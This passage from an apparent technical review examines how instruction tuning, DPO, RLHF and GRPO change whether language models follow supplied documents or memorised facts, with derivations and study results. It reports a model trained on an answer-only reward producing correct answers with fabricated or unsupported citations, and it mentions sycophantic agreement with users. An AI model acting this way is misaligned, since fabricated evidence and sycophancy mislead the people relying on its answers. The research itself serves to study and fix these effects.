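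The proof shows only that the reversal happens for some learning rate (the size of each update), one large enough that the first update overshoots the point where the two pushes balance. If attention to the context were the only number training could change, small updates would bring it to the balance point and leave it there. For the reversal to happen in a real model, something else probably has to keep that point moving.

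The analysis offers a likely explanation for the later fall in reliance on context. When training can also change the scores $v$, an update on a context-critical example makes its subject token more predictive of the answer, which means the model starts to memorise its training documents. Context-critical examples then gradually become non-context-critical and stop increasing the model's attention to the context.

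In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, average attention to the context also rose and then fell during tuning on Alpaca. Goyal and colleagues do not draw a causal conclusion from this. In a deep network, information from the context spreads to other tokens, so attention to the subject may also carry some of that information.

### Remedies and their costs

Removing non-context-critical examples is practical only if a dataset stores the context separately from the question, and many datasets do not. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried two other remedies based on their analysis.

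One fix the researchers tried was adding counterfactual documents to the training data, as Longpre and colleagues had done. For example, a document might give Chiang Mai as the capital of Thailand, with Chiang Mai as the correct answer, which penalises the model for relying on the subject, Thailand. The researchers added a set of passages with substituted names, equal to 10% of Alpaca's size. The tuned model improved notably on the biographies test, which also uses passages with swapped names, but not on the quotes test. Its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%.

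They attribute the drop in SQuAD accuracy to the added examples, which discourage factually correct answers, while SQuAD's passages support them. But a model that had simply learned to follow the passage should do well on SQuAD, where the passage always contains the answer. The drop suggests that the model had partly learned to avoid familiar answers, which also works on a counterfactual document and requires less reading. With TULU, the added passages made up only 1% of the data. SQuAD accuracy did not change significantly, but the gain on biographies was minimal and reliance on context kept declining.

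The other remedy was to train only the query and key weights, which determine where attention goes. This limits how much the model can memorise during tuning. It improved results on the world-facts test but not on the biographies or quotes tests, and it can lower benchmark scores because it restricts what the model can learn. If memorising the training documents were the main cause of the fall in reliance on context, this remedy should have helped on more of the tests.

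*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) changes the training examples instead. Standard instruction tuning trains the model to respond from the instruction alone, which rewards recall from memory whenever the response contains facts. This method places a relevant passage just before the response and computes the loss only on the response. Compared with standard tuning on the same amount of data, it raised accuracy on questions with conflicting passages from 54.1% to 75.1% for Llama-2-7B, from 60.7% to 72.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 58.2% to 71.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

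When the loss also covered the passage, the model recalled more of its prior knowledge and used the supplied passages less well. This is consistent with the idea that memorising training documents makes a model worse at using supplied text. The models that used passages better gradually lost the knowledge they had before tuning. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* suggests using one of these models when a document is available and a conventionally tuned one when it is not. The paper compares finished models, so it does not show whether reliance on context had peaked earlier in training.

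### Lost attention to the user's text

Instruction tuning can also make a model worse at using a document that doesn't contradict anything it has memorised. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared eight open base models with their official instruction-tuned versions on a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model must retrieve one sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. In their example, the sentence recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. No memorised fact competes with that sentence, so a model that fails to retrieve it is neglecting the text rather than overriding it from memory.

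Most of the tuned versions made more errors than their base models. Errors fell again when the researchers removed the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's text from the assistant's. The tuned models could therefore still find the sentence, but tuning had made them pay less attention to the user's text and more to the assistant's part of the conversation when the template was in place.

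Wang and colleagues tested whether attention was responsible by artificially increasing the attention two Llama-2 chat models gave to the user's text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, recall of the hidden sentence rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without the template. Attention seems to explain part of the loss, at least in this model. The change also slightly lowered the score on DROP, a test that requires arithmetic or counting with facts from a passage, so forcing more attention onto the document is not a good general fix.

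Like Goyal and colleagues, they attribute the bias to training examples that the model can answer from memory. They scored each example by how much attention a small tuned model gave to the user's text while processing the response. At their cutoff, only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with ChatGPT, counted as context-dependent, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM, another instruction dataset.

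Their remedy keeps every training example but adds a special token to the instructions that depend on context. The model can then learn to rely on memory when the token is absent, so examples it can answer from memory need not weaken its use of documents in general. Users can add the same token when they want the model to focus on a document.

Wang and colleagues tested this on nine combinations of model and dataset, with the token in every test prompt. SQuAD scores improved in all nine, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The largest gain on the hidden-sentence test came from Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, where recall rose from 33.8% to 70.1%. But that model's rating for general response quality fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, and ratings also fell in two other combinations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the token may also become associated with unrelated features of the marked examples, especially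 when there are few of them. None of these tests was designed to make the document conflict with the model's memory, so the gains may not carry over to cases where it does.

### Following instructions and staying with the document

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model to follow instructions damages its ability to rely on a supplied document, and vice versa. They first trained LLaMA-7B, Meta's original 2023 model, on question answering and summarisation tasks that require a supplied document, and then on general instructions, excluding examples that came with a context.

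The instruction-following score, which GPT-4 assigned, rose from 0.30 to 0.74, while faithfulness on summaries and free-form answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. A separate model scores faithfulness by checking whether the document supports each sentence of the response, so adding a true fact from memory can lower the score. Faithfulness fell relatively little when the model only had to extract a phrase from the document.

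The tuned model wrote longer responses, which leave more room for unsupported statements, but length does not explain the whole drop in faithfulness. Faithfulness also fell substantially among responses no longer than the reference answer. The drop may be partly ordinary forgetting, since the added training contained no documents. It is also consistent with the proof that training on pure recall examples pushes attention towards the subject.

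Conversely, training on the document tasks weakened instruction following. Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned on ShareGPT conversations, scored 0.79 for instruction following and 0.43 for faithfulness on summaries and free-form answers. After this training, its instruction-following score fell to 0.49 and its faithfulness score rose to 0.82. Its answers also became shorter, but instruction following still dropped by 22% among answers of similar length.

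The trade-off is much milder when a model trains on both kinds of data at once. Vicuna-7B trained on a mixture scored 0.75 for instruction following and 0.80 for faithfulness, close to the better result on each measure. So much of the conflict seems to come from training on one kind of data at a time.

Wu and colleagues improved on the mixture with a method called RESET. They sampled several responses to each training prompt, scored them automatically for faithfulness, instruction following and task performance, and trained the model further on the best ones. Training on 2,000 of these responses raised faithfulness to 0.92 and instruction following to 0.77. They used similar automatic scores to select the training responses and to evaluate the final model, so some of the gain may come from fitting those scores. But faithfulness also improved on datasets kept out of training.

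### Evidence from newer models

Goyal and colleagues found the inversion in models from 2023. Studies of newer models support parts of the pattern, but they compare finished base and tuned versions, so they cannot show whether reliance on context rises and then falls during training.

*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), which asks models questions about supplied tables, supports the initial rise. Llama-3.1-8B answered 5.14% correctly before instruction tuning and 68.22% afterwards. Base models often fail such tests because they do not carry out the task at all, which tuning corrects. The tuned model still did much worse when the researchers changed the tables to contradict real facts.

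In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that tuned models can rely on context less than their base models do. They gave each model a false fact in a short or a longer form. The short form was a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." The longer form was a brief passage that also described him as an NBA player and repeated the claim. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model followed the false fact.

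| Model | Short form, base | Short form, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Tuning greatly reduced reliance on the single sentence but had little effect on the passage, except in Qwen2.5. Pandere and colleagues regard the reduced reliance on the sentence as a sensible response to an unsupported falsehood. The same response would be a failure if the sentence were a true correction from the user, but their prompts do not test that case.

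The passage results look more reassuring than those of Goyal and colleagues, who saw reliance on context decline even with coherent passages. But the passages in the newer test were very short and stated the false answer plainly, whereas the earlier world-facts test placed it at varied positions in the text. The results may differ because the newer models use context better or because the newer test is easier.

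*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that tuning weakens the influence of context without removing it. On a set of factual questions, added context lowered the performance of three base models by 25.5%, 31.9% and 13.5%, and that of their tuned versions by 15.3%, 9.5% and 4.5%. The weaker influence helped here because the context was leading the models away from correct answers.

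Not every newer model becomes less reliant on context after tuning. Du and colleagues found that the tuned version of Qwen3-8B accepted false statements 18.1% more often than its base model, contrary to the general trend in their study. This fits Fouilhé and colleagues' result for the Qwen3 family. Both studies compare finished models, so neither can separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of the other training developers apply after pretraining.

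## What ordinary preference tuning does to context use

Developers usually follow instruction tuning with preference tuning, so many of the models compared above had gone through both. Ordinary preference data consist of pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked for general quality, not specifically to teach a model to use documents. The effect on context faithfulness depends on how the preferred response differs from the rejected one, and this follows from the loss that DPO minimises.

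### The DPO loss

Each training example has a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. If the user asks about a document, $x$ contains both the question and the document. DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, minimises the average over all examples of

$$-\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right].$$

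- $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. Each logarithm therefore measures how much more probable preference tuning has made a response.
- $m$ is the margin, which grows when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.
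- $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how far the model moves from the reference. With a small $\beta$, the probabilities must change a lot before the margin becomes large.
- $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ converts the margin into a number between 0 and 1.

At the start the two models are identical, so $m = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls towards zero as the margin grows.

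The document appears in this loss only as part of $x$, which is the same for both responses. If a change in the model makes both responses more probable by the same factor, the margin and the loss stay the same.

Reward-model training in RLHF has the same property. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for a response, the usual loss is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, which also depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores.

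### Three kinds of preference pair

Suppose that, from memory, a model would give a city's bus fare as £2, but a user supplies a document that gives it as £3. As a simplification, assume the model reads the document with probability $\lambda$ and always answers £3, or recalls with probability $1-\lambda$ and always answers £2. The wording can still vary, so let $R(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ when the model reads, and $M(y)$ its probability when the model recalls. A response $y$ that gives £3 then has probability $\lambda R(y)$, and one that gives £2 has probability $(1-\lambda)M(y)$.

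| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | $\pi(y^+)/\pi(y^-)$ | Effect on $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the document | £3, well worded | £3, badly worded | $\lambda R(y^+) / \lambda R(y^-)$ | None |
| Chosen follows the document, rejected recalls | £3 | £2 | $\lambda R(y^+) / (1-\lambda)M(y^-)$ | Rises |
| Chosen is true, rejected follows a false document | £2 | £3 | $(1-\lambda)M(y^+) / \lambda R(y^-)$ | Falls |

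When both responses follow the document, $\lambda$ cancels, so the model learns to prefer the better wording but not which source to use, however many such pairs the data contain. When only the chosen response follows the document, the loss falls as $\lambda$ rises, so training makes the model more faithful to the document. If the chosen response instead corrects a false document, lowering $\lambda$ reduces the loss, and the model becomes less faithful.

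The last two kinds of pair can contain the same prompt and the same two responses, word for word. A well-informed annotator chooses between the responses based on what the city actually charges, preferring £3 if the fare really has gone up and £2 if the document's £3 is a misprint. A model can't learn from such pairs to follow true documents and reject false ones unless the prompt contains a clue, such as a date, a named source or an implausible claim.

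When nothing indicates which source to use, pairs that favour the document and pairs that favour memory push $\lambda$ in opposite directions. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0.7, $\beta$ is 1, and pairs that favour the document outnumber the others by three to one. At the lowest average loss, the odds of using the document triple from 7:3 to 7:1, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.875. If the majority is reversed, $\lambda$ falls to about 0.44. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds would change by a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, and the model would almost always use the source the majority favoured. Real training normally stops well before that point, but the example shows how DPO can turn a modest imbalance in the data into a strong preference for one source.

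In ordinary use the document and the model's memory mostly agree, which needs a more general rule. If either source could produce either response, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\lambda R(y^+) + (1-\lambda)M(y^+)}{\lambda R(y^-) + (1-\lambda)M(y^-)},$$

and it rises with $\lambda$ only if $R(y^+)/R(y^-)$ is greater than $M(y^+)/M(y^-)$. Training thus favours whichever source separates the chosen response from the rejected one more sharply. If the model remembers a fact well and the document states it in an awkward way, a pair that rewards the correct answer can push the model towards memory even though the document contained that answer. This is close to the competition that Goyal and colleagues used to explain the rise and fall of context reliance during instruction tuning.

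A real model has no single parameter that controls how much it relies on the document, and training on one pair can change its behaviour on unrelated prompts. Still, experiments support the prediction for pairs that favour the document. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports that DPO on deliberately conflicting pairs raised context faithfulness on ConFiQA by 0.36 to 0.60, out of a maximum of 1, across five models. General preference datasets don't usually record which source each response drew on, so it is hard to know their mixture of pairs.

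### Whether judges recognise a grounded answer

The mixture depends partly on who ranks the responses. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, tested models as judges with ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 response pairs in which each prompt includes supplied context. The better response is the one that correctly answers or declines, depending on whether the context contains the answer. Ties are broken by faithfulness, then completeness, then conciseness. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better response in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score about 25%. OpenAI's o1 was the best of 20 models at 55.3%, and SFRJudge-70B, which was trained for judging, scored 51.4%. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, ran the same benchmark with simple pairwise scoring, where chance is 50%,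 and found that general-purpose models and specialist reward models did only slightly better than chance. Most favoured shorter responses, which helped them on conciseness but hurt them on completeness and on recognising a justified refusal. Some of this bias may come from the scoring, because the language models' scores were sums of token log-probabilities, and these sums tend to be lower for long responses. Training on pairs that rewarded grounded answers improved the results.

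Models that grade answers can also rely on memory over the supplied reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to grade answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a different name or term. Half of the candidate answers matched the reference, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would score about 50%. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was random. The judges mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the new reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's memory, which suggests that memory caused it.

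GPT-5 dropped only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same test. The version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before it answers dropped from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the version that answers directly dropped from 98.6% to 49.3%. So a developer's choice of judge could matter a great deal. If GPT-4o ranked the bus-fare responses and relied on the £2 fare from memory, it might reject the correct answer from the updated document, and the pair would then train the model to favor memory over the document. This is an inference, because Lee and colleagues tested grading against a reference and did not test preference ranking.

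### What DPO changed in Llama and OLMo models

In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) followed models through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses an outcome reward. They studied two sizes each of Llama 3 and OLMo 2, whose developers publish intermediate versions. For Llama-3.1-8B and both OLMo models, they used versions released by others. They trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama themselves on OLMo's SFT and DPO data to test it at intervals.

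One study examined which features of a document predict whether a model will use it, including length, fluency and the share of words in common with the question. Two of the study's three test sets contain counterfactual documents, one from Xie and colleagues and one from Goyal and colleagues. In the third, DRUID, the model checks claims against realistic evidence.

For each feature they calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen document the model followed has a higher value for that feature than a randomly chosen document it did not follow. An AUROC of 0.5 means the feature does not predict whether the model followed a document. For length, an AUROC well below 0.5 means the model mainly followed the shorter documents.

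SFT made every model, on every test set, increasingly follow documents that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. The paper's abstract refers to high length, but its results show a growing preference for shorter documents. These preferences are ill-suited to a RAG system, because a relevant report or contract may be long and may not repeat the user's words.

DPO returned the 1-billion-parameter Llama model roughly to where it had been before SFT, but it strengthened Llama-3.1-8B's preference for documents that resemble the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute the difference to the preference data. In the larger model's data, chosen responses shared more words with the prompt than rejected ones did, with a gap of 0.031 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The gap in the smaller model's data was 0.008. The direction of such gaps broadly matched the direction of each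 model's preferences after DPO. RLVR then mostly kept the direction that DPO had set.

If that explanation is right, preference data can change how a model treats documents even when none of the preference pairs are about documents. The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The features in the preference data describe responses, while those in the tests describe supplied documents, and a preference learned for one may not transfer to the other. The two Llama models also differ in size and SFT data as well as DPO data, and the pattern was less consistent on DRUID. Some of the gaps also seem to come from outliers. In the larger model's data, rejected responses had an average readability score of −166, against 45 for chosen ones, on a scale where ordinary prose scores between 0 and 100. A few responses with no sentence breaks could produce that average.

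These results also don't measure how often a model overrides the document. A model that follows 90% of documents and fails only on the longest 10% would have an AUROC for length of 0, which is as extreme as possible. A model that follows 10% of documents regardless of length would have an AUROC of 0.5, even though it is far less faithful to its documents.

The study's one measurement of the overall rate comes from the 1-billion-parameter Llama, where the share of answers that matched the document stayed at around 80% to 90% on both conflict sets throughout SFT and DPO. General-purpose DPO therefore had no large effect on this model's faithfulness, although it changed which documents the model followed. A model this small may have memorised few of the answers, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones. The SFT checkpoints were also 1,000 steps apart, so they could have missed an early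 peak like the one Goyal and colleagues found.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives other examples of models learning accidental patterns from their training data. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could plainly do the sum, but some feature of the question had apparently triggered a habit of contradicting the user. The researchers also studied Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 trained with the public data that Wangsajaya and colleagues used for their 8-billion-parameter model. They traced several of its failures to patterns in the SFT data that had survived preference tuning and reinforcement learning. A model with such a habit could reject a correct document because of how the user phrased the question, and a conflict test would count this as reliance on memory.

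### Llama-2 before and after RLHF

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison involving RLHF in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*. They tested Llama-2-7B and its chat version, which Meta had trained with SFT and then RLHF. They altered the passage for each question by entity substitution. They then gave the model three options, the passage's answer, the original answer and "None of the above", and recorded the probability it assigned to each option letter.

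Both versions gave almost the same probability to the passage's answer as to the original answer, whether the prompt told the model to use the passage or presented the passage as someone's opinion. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can answer from either source, and this was the starting point for their training method.

The result suggests that Meta's SFT and RLHF together did not give the chat model a clear preference for the document on this test. RLHF may still have had an effect, because SFT and RLHF could have moved the model in opposite directions.

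Equal probabilities might also mean that the model doesn't understand the multiple-choice format and is spreading its probability evenly over the letters without using either source. Results from Vicuna-7B, which is also built on Llama-2, give this some support. It put more of its total probability on the three letters than either of the other models did, and it preferred the passage's answer more clearly, though it still gave the original answer a probability of about 0.25. In free-text answers on ConFiQA, Llama-2-7B gave the document's answer more than twice as often as the memorised one. The questions were different, but the contrast is a reason not to read equal letter probabilities as a 50% override rate.

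### Other comparisons across training stages

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared four public versions of OLMo-2-7B on a task that can't be solved from memory. The prompt pairs each of several names with a randomly assigned word, followed by distracting text. The model must then give the word paired with one of the names.

| Version of OLMo-2-7B | Errors in 400 trials |
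|---|---|
| Base | 194 |
| After SFT | 58 |
| After DPO | 49 |
| After RLVR | 48 |

Nearly all the improvement came with SFT. The model made nine fewer errors after DPO, but that could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Preference tuning seems to have added little to this model's ability to find information in its prompt, so if DPO changes how often a model overrides a document, it probably does so by changing which source the model uses when its memory and the document conflict. This test can't show whether that changed, because the model had nothing in memory that competed with the prompt.

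Du and colleagues found that tuned models generally accepted false statements less often than base models, which offers limited support at best for the idea that preference tuning makes models defer more to the prompt. The idea is still plausible, because people may favour responses that accept what they have said. A model trained on their judgements could learn to agree with users even when they are wrong, which is known as sycophancy, and might accept a supplied document for the same reason. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive phrasings in the study, but that result is an average that includes the base models, so it doesn't show that preference tuning was responsible.

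Tuning can also change how many facts a model is able to state, which complicates all comparisons of base and tuned models. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 0.116 higher than the instruction-tuned version on a test of factual recall and did better on every type of fact. That gap is larger than the one between Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored 0.613 and 0.534 on the same test. The base model completed sentences while the tuned one answered in a chat, so the format may account for part of the difference. If a tuned model states fewer memorised answers, its override rate will look lower, for the same reason that knowing more facts can raise a model's $M_R$ on ConFiQA.

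None of these studies isolates the effect of RLHF on override. That would require testing one model immediately before and after RLHF on general preference data, using facts that both versions can state without a document. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) note that recent studies of conflicts between memory and observation in agents also do not compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. They make that comparison with small models in a puzzle world, but they train with outcome rewards rather than preference judgements.

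## Why rewarding only the final answer can leave the document unread

An outcome reward avoids the judges' biases described above because a program compares the final answer with a key. In the examples below, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. What the model learns from that reward depends on the training algorithm.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

A common choice is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model produces a group of $N$ responses, or rollouts, to the same prompt. If rollout $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage in the simplest version of the algorithm is

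$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j.$$

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Some versions also divide each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group.

Suppose that in the bus fare example the document and the answer key both give £3, but the model remembers £2. If two of eight rollouts read the document and answer £3, while the other six recall £2, the mean reward is 0.25. Each rollout that read the document has an advantage of +0.75 and each that relied on memory has an advantage of −0.25, so the update makes reading more likely.

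If the document instead gives £2, which matches both memory and the key, all eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, however many of the rollouts read the document. The model also learns nothing if the document gives £3 and all eight rollouts recall £2. The mean is then 0 and every advantage is again zero, even though this is when the model most needs correcting.

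A group of rollouts can also push the model towards memory when the document is right. Suppose the document and the model's memory agree, four rollouts answer from the document and four from memory, and one of those using the document misreads a table. The mean reward is 0.875, so the seven correct rollouts each have an advantage of +0.125 and the incorrect one has −0.875. The advantages add up to −0.5 for the rollouts that used the document and +0.5 for those that used memory, so the update favours recall.

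### When recall scores higher than reading

A few conflicts between the documents and the model's memory can determine whether reading or recall scores higher. Suppose a training set has 100 questions, each with a document, and the answer key always follows the document. In five cases, the document contradicts the model's memory. A model that always reads the document gets 90% of the answers right. A model that always answers from memory gets those five wrong and 94% of the other 95 right, for a score of 89.3%, or 0.7 points lower. If none of the documents contradicted its memory, it would score 94%, four points higher than the model that reads.

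More generally, let $a$ be the accuracy of reading, $m$ the accuracy of recall when document and memory agree, and $c$ the share of questions on which they conflict. Reading earns more when

$$a > (1-c)\,m, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad c > 1 - \frac{a}{m}.$$

With the numbers above, reading earns more reward than recall only if conflicts make up more than 4.3% of the questions. If the documents are long and reading succeeds only 80% of the time, the threshold rises to 14.9%. If reading is more accurate than recall, it earns more reward even without conflicts. An outcome reward should therefore favour reading when the model can recall few of the answers, as with private documents, and is most likely to favour recall on well-known facts.

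A model could do better than either, scoring 93.8, by answering the 95 questions from memory and the other five from the document. But it would have to look at the document closely enough to notice the conflict.

### Learning an action the model rarely takes

Even when reading the document would earn more reward, training can reinforce reading only if the model does it in some rollouts. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues studied this problem in a puzzle world where they knew what the model had learned and what it should do.

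In each puzzle, an obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the exit, and two tools lie beside it. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time. In a few games the chest has changed, so the key never works and the other tool, such as a hammer, does. A failed key produces the same message in both cases. If 5% of chests have changed, the probability that this one has changed after $k$ failures is

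$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k},$$

which is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. On the last attempt the hammer wins with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$, so the hammer is the better choice once $\pi$ exceeds 0.44. The player should try the key twice and then switch.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on nine million games by a scripted player, who switched tools with probability $\pi(k)$. The models learned to switch with almost the same probabilities. The researchers then trained them with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. The share of probability on the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two. For rules that changed 30% of the time, one failure already justified switching, and the share after one failure rose from 67% to 84%. Training moved the models towards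 the better choice, whether that was the key or the hammer, even though most winning games used the key.

The result was different when the original games rarely showed an early switch. When the scripted players switched in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 21 of 30 training runs learned to switch, but when they switched in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Although switching was the better choice, GRPO reduced the model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half in those 90 runs, because nearly all the successful rollouts used the key.

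Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed from the expected number of groups in which at least one rollout switched and won. With about 35 such groups, a run had a 50% chance of learning to switch. The chance was 10% with 10 groups and 90% with 80. The total number of rollouts mattered less. With 102,400 rollouts, nine of ten runs succeeded in groups of 4 but only one of ten in groups of 256, because a second win in a group adds little. More training also helped in the 1-in-232 case, where 15 of 20 runs learned to switch with four or eight times the original budget.

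To apply such a count to the invented example above, suppose the model reads the document in only 1% of rollouts and training uses groups of eight. A group on a conflicting document then has about a 7% chance of containing a rollout that succeeds by reading it, so 100 questions, five of them with conflicting documents, would produce about 0.35 useful groups on average. Getting 35 useful groups would take about 10,000 questions, compared with about 700 for a model that already reads the document half the time.

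The threshold of 35 depends on the puzzle and the training settings, so these figures are not forecasts. At lower learning rates, for example, runs needed two to three times as many successful groups. But the same constraint applies to documents, because a GRPO group whose rewards are all equal has zero advantages in any task.

Other parts of the result may not carry over. The models had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 words, and their evidence was a short series of their own failures. The models already used that evidence almost perfectly before reinforcement learning, whereas a model that neglects a document may not have extracted the relevant facts at all. Most runs also learned to switch either for all nine test rules or for none, perhaps because the rules shared one simple pattern. Real documents vary much more. The researchers tried the puzzles on OLMo-3-7B, but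 it won only 60% of ordinary games, too few to train it this way. A September 2026 audit, covered later, compares GRPO with other training methods on a single language model.

Long documents make success rarer still, because an answer may depend on several passages. Suppose it needs three, and the model picks out each with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. Finding the first helps only if the model also finds the other two, which happens 1% of the time. The reward's push towards the first passage is then 100 times weaker than if that passage were enough on its own. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, prove a general version of this. For passage $j$, the push is at most

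$$p_j(1-p_j)\,\bar\delta_j\,\Pr(E_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of selecting the passage, $\bar\delta_j$ is the most it can add to the expected reward, and $E_j$ is the event that the model has also selected the other passages that make it useful. Their proof doesn't model memory directly, but it suggests what memory would do. If the model can already recall the answer, the passage adds little to the expected reward, and the push becomes weaker still.

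Researchers trained three models on 46,000 questions about long texts. Rewarding only the final answer lowered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score from 75.2 to 73.2 on RULER-QA, a synthetic test of combining facts from long texts. Adding a reward for selecting the right passages, which a later section covers, raised the score to 88.9. The two smaller models gained about 2 and 5 points with the answer-only reward, so it can teach a model something about finding evidence.

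### Correct medical answers with unsupported evidence

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) measured how an answer-only reward changes a model's use of documents it retrieves itself. Their model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, searches clinical guidelines, a medical database and research abstracts. It then summarizes the evidence with numbered citations and gives an answer.

The researchers first used SFT on 38,000 example searches and answers from stronger models. They kept only examples with correct answers whose claims an automatic checker found well supported. They then applied GRPO to separate questions, mostly from medical exams, with eight rollouts per question. They rewarded one version of the model for correct answers alone and gave another a "gated" reward that also required supported claims.

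| Measure | SFT only | Answer-only reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on four medical tests, % | 69.6 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| Fabrication rate, % | 16.5 | 31.8 | 4.7 |
| Coverage of physicians' reference claims, 0–100 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 82.6 |
| Accuracy with irrelevant documents, % | 61.3 | 69.4 | 58.5 |
| Accuracy with no document text, % | 57.9 | 67.8 | 54.6 |

The answer-only reward raised accuracy by five points and nearly doubled the fabrication rate. That rate is the share of claims that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged to be uncited or unsupported by the cited documents, so a true claim with no citation counts as fabricated.

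One case shows both kinds of error. After retrieving a single guideline, the model correctly recommended two drugs for a patient with diabetes and heart disease. It then added, without a citation, that one of the drugs reduced major cardiovascular events by 38%. In the trial it named, the drug reduced those events by 14% and cardiovascular deaths by 38%. Another uncited claim, about the level of kidney function at which patients can take the drug, roughly matched the official labelling but also counted as fabricated.

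Missing citations explain only part of the increase. Two physicians checked 300 claims that had citations and found 29.9% unsupported in the answer-only version, compared with 5.2% in the gated version. The sample oversampled claims that GPT-5.5 had flagged, so these percentages do not estimate the overall rates, but they confirm that the gap exists.

The last two rows of the table are the best evidence that the model had come to rely on memory. The researchers replaced the retrieved text with text for unrelated questions, or removed it. Irrelevant text reportedly lowered accuracy by 5.2 points for the answer-only version and 16.6 for the gated one. Those drops may not be exact, because the starting accuracies match the averages for the full tests, while the replacement test used 800 questions. Comparing the versions under the same altered conditions avoids this problem. With irrelevant documents,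 the answer-only version was about eight points more accurate than the SFT model and 11 more than the gated one. It had become better at answering without useful evidence. That helps when retrieval fails, but it also means that a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model used the documents.

#### The gated reward

The gated reward is

$$R = r_{\text{acc}}\cdot \mathbf{1}[r_{\text{faith}}>0] + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}.$$

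Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A separate model scores how well the cited text supports each claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average score. Otherwise it is −0.5. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer earns credit only if all the claims pass. The last two terms reward relevant searches and penalise a large number of searches, which discourages the model from collecting citations until one happens to fit.

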